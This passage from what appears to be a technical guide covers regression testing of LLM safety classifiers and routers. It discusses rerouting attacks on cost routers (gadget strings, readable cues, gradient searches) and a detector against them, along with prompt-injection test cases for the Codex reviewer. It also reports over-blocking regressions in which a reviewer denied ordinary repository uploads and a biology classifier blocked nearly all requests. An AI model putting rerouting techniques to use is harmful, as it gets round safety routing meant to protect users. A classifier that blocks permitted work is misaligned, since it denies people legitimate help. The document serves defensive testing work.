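A team can compare two runs only if it knows what changed between them. In *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, a forum thread about a developer's filter for language models, one reply recommends saving the code version, a hash of the dataset (a short fingerprint that changes if any of the text does), the model and provider version, the system prompt, the scoring settings and a trace of every test. For a router, the record should also contain the threshold, the tokeniser and the model that answered.

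Many vendors let customers pin a dated version of a model, which is worth doing but may not pin the safety classifiers around it. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 while the model kept its name. A customer who had recorded only that name could not have explained a sudden change in routes. If the fallback starts answering more requests while the classifier's decisions stay the same, the team should look for a usage limit or an outage.

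One test can also influence the next. In Codex, three denials in a row stop the current turn, as do ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If a tester sent a series of harmful actions in one turn, most of them would never reach the reviewer. The reviewer's earlier decisions might also affect its later ones. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a page listing one OpenAI engineer's code changes, includes a March 2026 change that let Codex reuse one reviewer session for several approvals to save time. The engineer made Codex clear the reviewer's history before each review and added a regression test to check that earlier reviews don't leak into later ones. A test suite for any classifier that keeps a session open should include a similar test that sends the same request first in a fresh session and then after several denials.

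### Handling harmful test text

Every developer on a project can normally read its CI logs, and on an open-source project everyone can, so the logs shouldn't contain harmful seeds, working gadgets or successful cues. The team can keep these in a separate store with its own access list, and log only each test's number, category and result. A person with access to the store can then look up the text of a failed test.

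The team should also control who can start a run that reads the store. If the CI system automatically runs anyone's proposed changes to the test script, an outside contributor could add a line that prints the harmful text. Runs for outside contributors should use only the harmless tests until a team member has approved the code.

Held-out tests lose their value as people use them. Once a developer has read a failing request and changed the classifier to catch it, a pass on that request no longer shows how the classifier handles new ones. The request can move to the frozen set to check whether the fault returns, and a new one should replace it. Information can leak even if nobody reads the requests. If a team tries 20 versions and releases whichever scores best on the held-out set, part of that score is luck. Using the set only before a release slows the leakage.

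A team might write 200 extra seeds, hold them all back, and replace 50 every three months. The new seeds may be harder than the old ones, so a drop in the pass rate might come from the seeds rather than the classifier. Running the old version of the classifier on the new seeds as well shows how much of the drop comes from the seeds.

### Four testing tools

Teams can use existing open-source tools for some of this work. Four widely used ones are promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

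| Tool | Rewording | Custom scoring | Use in CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | "Buffs" that paraphrase, translate or encode its attack prompts | Detectors written in Python | Runs from the command line and writes a report for a script to check |
| promptfoo | Attack strategies that rephrase, translate or encode prompts | Checks written in JavaScript or Python, or a model as judge | Ready-made GitHub integration, a pass-rate limit, and an error code when tests fail |
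| PyRIT | "Converters" that change tone, tense, language or encoding, and can be chained | Scorers written in Python | A Python library, for which the team writes the CI script |
| Inspect | Loads frozen variants as a dataset | Scorers and metrics written in Python, including clustered standard errors | Runs from the command line, repeats tests, and keeps detailed logs for a script to check |

For the small set, promptfoo needs the least extra work because it already connects test results to a gate. Inspect fits the nightly run better because it can repeat each test and calculate standard errors that account for paraphrases sharing a seed. Before a release, garak and PyRIT are useful for generating new attacks.

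All four tools need some adaptation to test a router. They were built mainly to judge a model's answers, so the tester has to write a connector that returns the route and a scorer that compares it with the seed's route. The tester should check and freeze any variants the tools generate, as with other paraphrases, and record each tool's version, because a new version may produce different variants from the same seeds.

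### The Codex regression of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw a change to the Codex reviewer, which is named Guardian in the code. The most detailed account, the blog article *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that Codex 0.144.0, released on 9 July, contained a new reviewer prompt intended to detect dangerous actions better. The reviewer then treated ordinary uploads of code to users' private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI restored the old version in 0.144.2 on 13 July.

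OpenAI's release notes support only part of this account. As the article quotes it, the note for 0.144.2 describes "rolling back a prompting regression" and restoring the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour. It doesn't mention private repositories or false alarms. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the release date of 9 July, but its changelog mentions no change to the reviewer. However, the changelog covers only changes since the last test version before 0.144.0, so the new prompt could have arrived earlier.

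The rollback is therefore well supported, but the article is the only source for the blocked uploads. The article also lists complaints about OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier, a separate system, so the number of complaints doesn't show how many people the regression affected.

If the account is right, a paraphrase test could have missed the fault, because a reviewer that denies every wording of "push this to my private repository" has a flip rate of zero. A test case labelled harmless would have caught it. In this case, a user asks Codex to push an ordinary change to their own private repository, and the reviewer should approve. A paired harmful case, in which Codex tries to send the same code to a server the user never mentioned, would fail if someone fixed the fault by making the reviewer approve every upload.

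OpenAI had a suitable measure of false alarms. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) took actions from OpenAI's internal traffic in March that users had approved, and found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of those that needed review. But an average can hide a fault confined to one kind of action. Suppose uploads to private repositories make up 2% of reviewed actions and the new prompt denies all of them. The approval rate falls only to

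> 0.98 × 99.1% ≈ 97.1%

A gate that required 95% would let the change through. Comparing the old and new versions on the same 1,000 actions would reveal about 20 new denials, all of the same kind, and a limit for each category would block the change.

The rollback also restored the request format and tool behaviour, so the fault may not have been in the prompt's wording alone. A test that gave the reviewer a saved request in the old format might have passed while the live product failed. At least some tests should therefore start with a user's instruction and run through the whole product. Companies that use Codex can build such tests from their own work, because Codex keeps transcripts of reviewer sessions on the user's computer by default. They would first have to remove any passwords and private data.

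Had a company been running such tests every night, it could have found the fault by 10 July and stayed on the previous release.

### Other published practice

Few organisations describe how they test changes to a safety classifier, and OpenAI's account of the Codex reviewer is one of the fullest. In it, Trębacz and colleagues measured false alarms on real traffic. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so they used artificial cases to measure missed detections. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent did something harmful and 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions were meant to make the agent leak secrets, upload data or run hostile code. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering to the hidden-instruction cases, the denial rate for that group fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the extra misses too minor to deny.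 In production, OpenAI tracks approval rates, delays, how often users override a denial, and which commands the reviewer flags most.

The approval figure may overstate false alarms because every action that a user approved counts as harmless. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so some of the 0.9% that the reviewer denied may have been harmful. OpenAI published these results without saying what score a new version must reach before release.

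*A Bidirectional LLM Firewall* describes a much smaller project in more detail, though nobody else has checked the results. The filter's CI gate uses HarmBench, and the developer also built separate suites of 400 attacks that disguise text with unusual characters and 400 harmless texts in languages such as Japanese and Russian. In the first full run, the filter caught 54.5% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 65.0% of the harmless texts. All 44 of the project's unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, passed in the same update, so a gate that ran only those tests would have accepted a filter that flagged harmless texts more often than attacks.

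After the developer changed how the filter handles disguised characters and adjusted its thresholds, the filter caught 90.2% of the attacks and flagged 6.8% of the harmless texts. Before the repair, the developer wanted to catch over 90% of attacks and flag under 5% of harmless texts, but the update on the repaired filter listed targets of over 70% and under 30%. The false alarm rate missed the original target but easily met the new one. A team can guard against loosened targets by storing the gate's limits with the code and requiring someone other than the classifier's developer to approve any change to them.

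## Repairing failures and retesting

A failed test shows that a request took the wrong route, but not why. The classifier in the running example misses 126 of the 1,000 harmful paraphrases, and retraining can fix only some of those failures. Retraining can't correct a wrong label in the test set, and it won't help if the service doesn't use the classifier's score.

### Finding the cause

The tester reads each failed paraphrase, then checks the log for its score and the model that answered. The findings might look like this (the figures are invented):

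| Finding | Cases | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase lost the harmful intent | 9 of the 126 misses | Wrong label | Correct or remove the test |
| The score is between 0.4 and 0.5 | 21 of the 126 | Possibly a badly placed threshold | Compare other thresholds |
| The score is below 0.4 | 96 of the 126 | Wording that the training data lacked | Add examples and retrain |
| The score is above 0.5, but the requested model answered | 5 other requests | A route that ignores the score | Fix the routing software |

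Removing the nine bad tests leaves 117 misses in 991 paraphrases, which lowers the miss rate from 12.6% to 11.8% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The tester should also reread a sample of the paraphrases that passed, because removing bad tests only from the failures makes any classifier look better.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the 21 near misses. If 60 harmless paraphrases also score between 0.4 and 0.5, the share of harmless paraphrases diverted would rise from 8.5% to 14.5%, over the gate's 10% ceiling, so the threshold should stay where it is. If only 10 do, the share would rise to 9.5%, and lowering it is probably worthwhile.

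Most of the 96 low scores come from the ten seeds that the classifier also missed in their original wording. For those seeds, the training data may lack the subject as well as the wording, and adding more paraphrases of requests it already covers won't help.

### One target for every wording

Adding labelled examples is the ordinary way to fill such a gap. Pinneri and Louizos developed a method that needs no labels and trains a guard model to give all wordings of an answer the same score. They first score each set of paraphrases with the existing guard and select sets for training, partly by how much the scores vary. They then calculate one target for each set and adjust the guard to reduce

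> loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where n is the number of paraphrases, pᵢ is the score of one of them and p̂ is the target. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which takes a single graphics card.

The choice of target matters. For example, five wordings of one answer might score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95, where a score near 1 means safe, the same scale as in the earlier tests of these guards.

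| Target | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score | 0.51 |
| Median | The middle score | 0.30 |
| Skew-aware | The 25th percentile, because a few scores are unusually high | 0.25 |

With the mean as its target, the guard learns to call all five wordings safe, although it originally called three of them unsafe. The skew-aware method avoids this by checking which way the scores lean. It converts them to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and calculates

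> skew = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

from the three quartiles. Here the skew is 0.82, which means that the upper scores are spread far above the rest. In that case the method sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few scores are unusually low, it uses a high target, such as the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it aims slightly below the middle.

Without labels, the method can't detect when most of the scores are wrong. If a guard misses the harm in most wordings of an answer and catches it in a few, training toward the target will make it miss the harm in all of them. A team with labelled seeds can prevent this by leaving out any set whose target falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

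Bad paraphrases do more damage in training than in testing because they teach the guard to ignore differences that matter. Pinneri and Louizos therefore favour a strict cut-off on their judge's confidence for training data, even though it rejects many good paraphrases.

### What the training changed

The researchers compared the three targets on the same six guards. The table gives the average for the three larger guards, then for the three smaller ones.

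| Target | Ambiguous answers that flipped | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% / 3.2% | −0.7% / −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% / 12.0% | −0.6% / −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% / 31.7% | +2.8% / +2.4% |

Averaging gave the fewest flips, but seems to have done so by pushing scores towards "safe". Some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe, so the researchers couldn't calculate a flip rate for such answers. They describe this as robustness in a trivial sense. A team that chose its repair by flip rate alone would have picked averaging despite this shift towards "safe".

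With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate over the three score bins fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six. The results were less favourable when answers were split at the real threshold of 0.5 instead of into bins, and also for the four unusual styles, which were not used in training. Each cell shows the share of answers that flipped before and after training.

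| Guard model | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Confidently safe, unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
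| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

Flips became less common among answers labelled unsafe but more common among answers labelled safe for five of the six guards. Since the guards label most answers safe, the total number of flips may well have risen.

Even the improvement on unsafe answers may be smaller than it looks. For Llama Guard 1B, the flip rate before training fits 31 flips in 39 answers, and the rate afterwards fits 32 in 87. If those are the true counts, about as many answers flipped as before, and the rate fell because the retrained guard labelled more answers unsafe. One of the researchers' examples also suggests that training made the guards stricter. Llama Guard 8B's safety score for a remark that women avoid computer science because it is hard fell from 0.94 to 0.44 after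 training. The new decision is arguably better, but making a guard stricter is different from making it more consistent.

In unseen styles, flips fell for all six guards on confidently unsafe answers but rose for three of the six on confidently safe ones. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on the safe answers, for example, rose from 18.90% to 26.85%. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to unseen styles, but the results consistently support this only for the unsafe answers. The same small model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, and the researchers say human-written ones would be a stronger test.

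Training can also remove a correct distinction. It lowered Llama Guard 8B's safety score for "Prevent any unauthorized access." from 0.90 to 0.44, so the guard now labels this ordinary security advice unsafe.

Retraining changes what a score means, so the team has to choose the threshold again. Granite Guardian 8B's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.087 to 0.127 even as its accuracy improved.

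### A threshold from paraphrases

A provider that can't retrain a classifier can still change how it uses the scores. Punjabi proposes giving each request its own threshold, based on paraphrases. The method reuses the audit's ranking of a request among its paraphrases. With nine paraphrases, a rule that flags a request only if it outscores all nine has a false alarm rate of at most

> 1 / (9 + 1) = 10%

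This guarantee assumes that a harmless request and its paraphrases are exchangeable, meaning that every ranking of their scores is equally likely. The audit's results show that this assumption didn't hold exactly for any of the five classifiers.

Calibration brought false alarms on harmless content to between 11% and 23%. At their default thresholds, the classifiers had rejected 5% to 92% of harmless paraphrases, so the worst of them improved greatly. But if the two sets of figures cover comparable requests, the classifier that started at 5% must have got worse.

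After calibration, the classifiers caught 10% to 42% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, down from 36% to 100%. Four of the five caught only 10% to 14%, which is hardly better than flagging one request in ten at random.

One likely reason is that the paraphrases of a harmful request are harmful too. A classifier that recognises the harm in every wording gives all ten texts similar scores, so the original has only about a one-in-ten chance of ranking first. Such a rule would penalise the consistency that a paraphrase test rewards. Punjabi instead takes the 42% for Llama Guard 4 as a sign that the model has learned to treat paraphrases alike. That could be right if the paraphraser softened the harmful prompts, because a classifier that responds to meaning would then rank the originals higher. Settling the question would require checking the paraphrases.

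Punjabi also describes a split-conformal variant that is easier to deploy. Such methods set a threshold in advance from the scores of a sample of harmless requests, and they work only if live traffic resembles the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested this for detectors that read a model's internal signals, using 200 curated harmless prompts to set thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. Chance could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded 9% on real users' requests. One detector had fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally large sample of real requests, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. A provider should therefore calibrate on recent harmless requests to its own service.

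### A detector in front of the router

Another option is to leave the router unchanged and block manipulated requests before they reach it. Zhang and colleagues built a detector, RerouteGuard, to do this for cost routers. They took 11,557 ordinary questions that all four routers rated as easy and added text from three kinds of attack: gadgets found using the router's scores, gadgets found using its gradients, and readable cues.

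The detector learns from pairs of questions. Some pairs contain two ordinary questions or two altered ones, and others contain one of each. About half of the mixed pairs match a question with an altered version of itself, so the only difference is the added text. The training combines two aims:

> loss = 0.65 × pair classification + 0.35 × contrast

The first term trains the detector to recognise whether two questions are of the same kind. The second moves its internal representations of similar questions closer together and those of different questions further apart. RerouteGuard compares each new request with four ordinary questions and blocks it if the detector labels at least three of the pairs "different". This takes about 9 milliseconds.

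Zhang and colleagues report that the detector caught 100% of existing attacks. They put the average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one part of the paper and below 4% in another. In a separate test on 11,421 harder questions without added text, it wrongly blocked about 4%. Training on pairs seems to matter, because a version trained on single questions wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice and maths questions. Simpler repairs also did worse, and letting the four routers vote on each route stopped almost none of the attacks.

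The tests used new strings and mostly new types of question, but every string came from one of the three attack methods in the training data, so the tests don't show whether RerouteGuard would catch a different kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by training on gadgets alone and testing on readable cues. They also didn't run the detector on the 250 harmful prompts from their earlier safety experiment, so its value for a safety router is unknown.

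The detector was tested against attackers who knew about it. Searches that used the detector's scores never succeeded, but those that used its gradients still rerouted 26% to 32% of requests, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. The score-based searches may have failed partly because they scored each string alone, while the gradient search scored strings together with questions.

### Anthropic's biology classifier

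Fable 5's biology classifier needed a broader repair because its original rules were too wide. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Over several weeks in summer 2026, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, got comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It then verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. By Anthropic's own measurement, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

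The following month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as a fall in how often benign requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. The August figure covered all biology fallbacks, including those on dual-use requests the classifier is meant to catch. If 100 fallbacks became 15, either at least 85 of the original 100 were on requests the new rules allow, or the new classifier misses some requests it should still catch. The first explanation is plausible for a classifier that blocked nearly everything, but we can't rule out the second from the percentage alone.

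Neither announcement gives a missed-detection rate. Anthropic didn't disclose what share of harmful or dual-use biology requests the classifier caught before and after the update, how many requests it tested the classifier on, or whether it reworded any of them. Some secrecy is reasonable because examples of missed requests would help attackers, but an overall rate would reveal much less.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports both the share of harmful examples that the cyber classifiers flagged and how often they blocked defensive work. Anthropic had added attacks to their training data from its automated red teamers, which are programs that look for ways past the safeguards. The classifiers flagged all the harmful examples and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did. Because those examples could no longer reveal further improvement, Anthropic also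 commissioned attacks from outside testers. The card has no equivalent section on the biology classifier's coverage.

Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the new cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A tester comparing the old and new classifiers would first have to relabel requests for this work as allowed, or the new classifier would appear to miss them.

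### Retesting in three stages

Instead of training on the failed paraphrases themselves, the team should work out what they have in common, write training examples of that kind from other seeds, and keep the failed cases for testing. The retest then has three stages:

1. **The failed cases.** The tester reruns them with their seeds, their other paraphrases and their harmless partners. For a routing fault, the requests have to go through the whole service. If the failures remain, the diagnosis was probably wrong.
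2. **The full suite.** The old and repaired versions both run on the same frozen texts with the same corrected labels. The tester compares missed detections and false alarms separately and looks for requests that only the new version gets wrong.
3. **Held-out tests.** These use harmful and harmless seeds that played no part in the repair, preferably with paraphrases from a different generator. The tester also runs a new gadget search against the repaired classifier and includes at least one type of attack that the team left out of training.

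Suppose the team in the running example adds training examples for the 96 low-scoring misses. The held-out set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless seeds with five paraphrases each, and the results look like this (again invented):

| Test | Old version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Failed cases still missed | 96 of 96 | 20 of 96 |
| Full suite, harmful missed | 117 of 991 (11.8%) | 41 of 991 (4.1%) |
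| Full suite, harmless diverted | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |
| Held-out, harmful missed | 62 of 500 (12.4%) | 45 of 500 (9.0%) |
| Held-out, harmless diverted | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 63 of 500 (12.6%) |

On the full suite, missed detections fell by nearly two thirds and false alarms hardly changed. Those results alone would justify a release, but on the held-out seeds, missed detections fell by only about a quarter and false alarms rose above the 10% ceiling. The classifier has probably learned to flag the vocabulary of the new examples as well as the harm in them. The team should keep the old version in service, add a harmless counterpart for each new harmful example, and restart the retest from the first stage.
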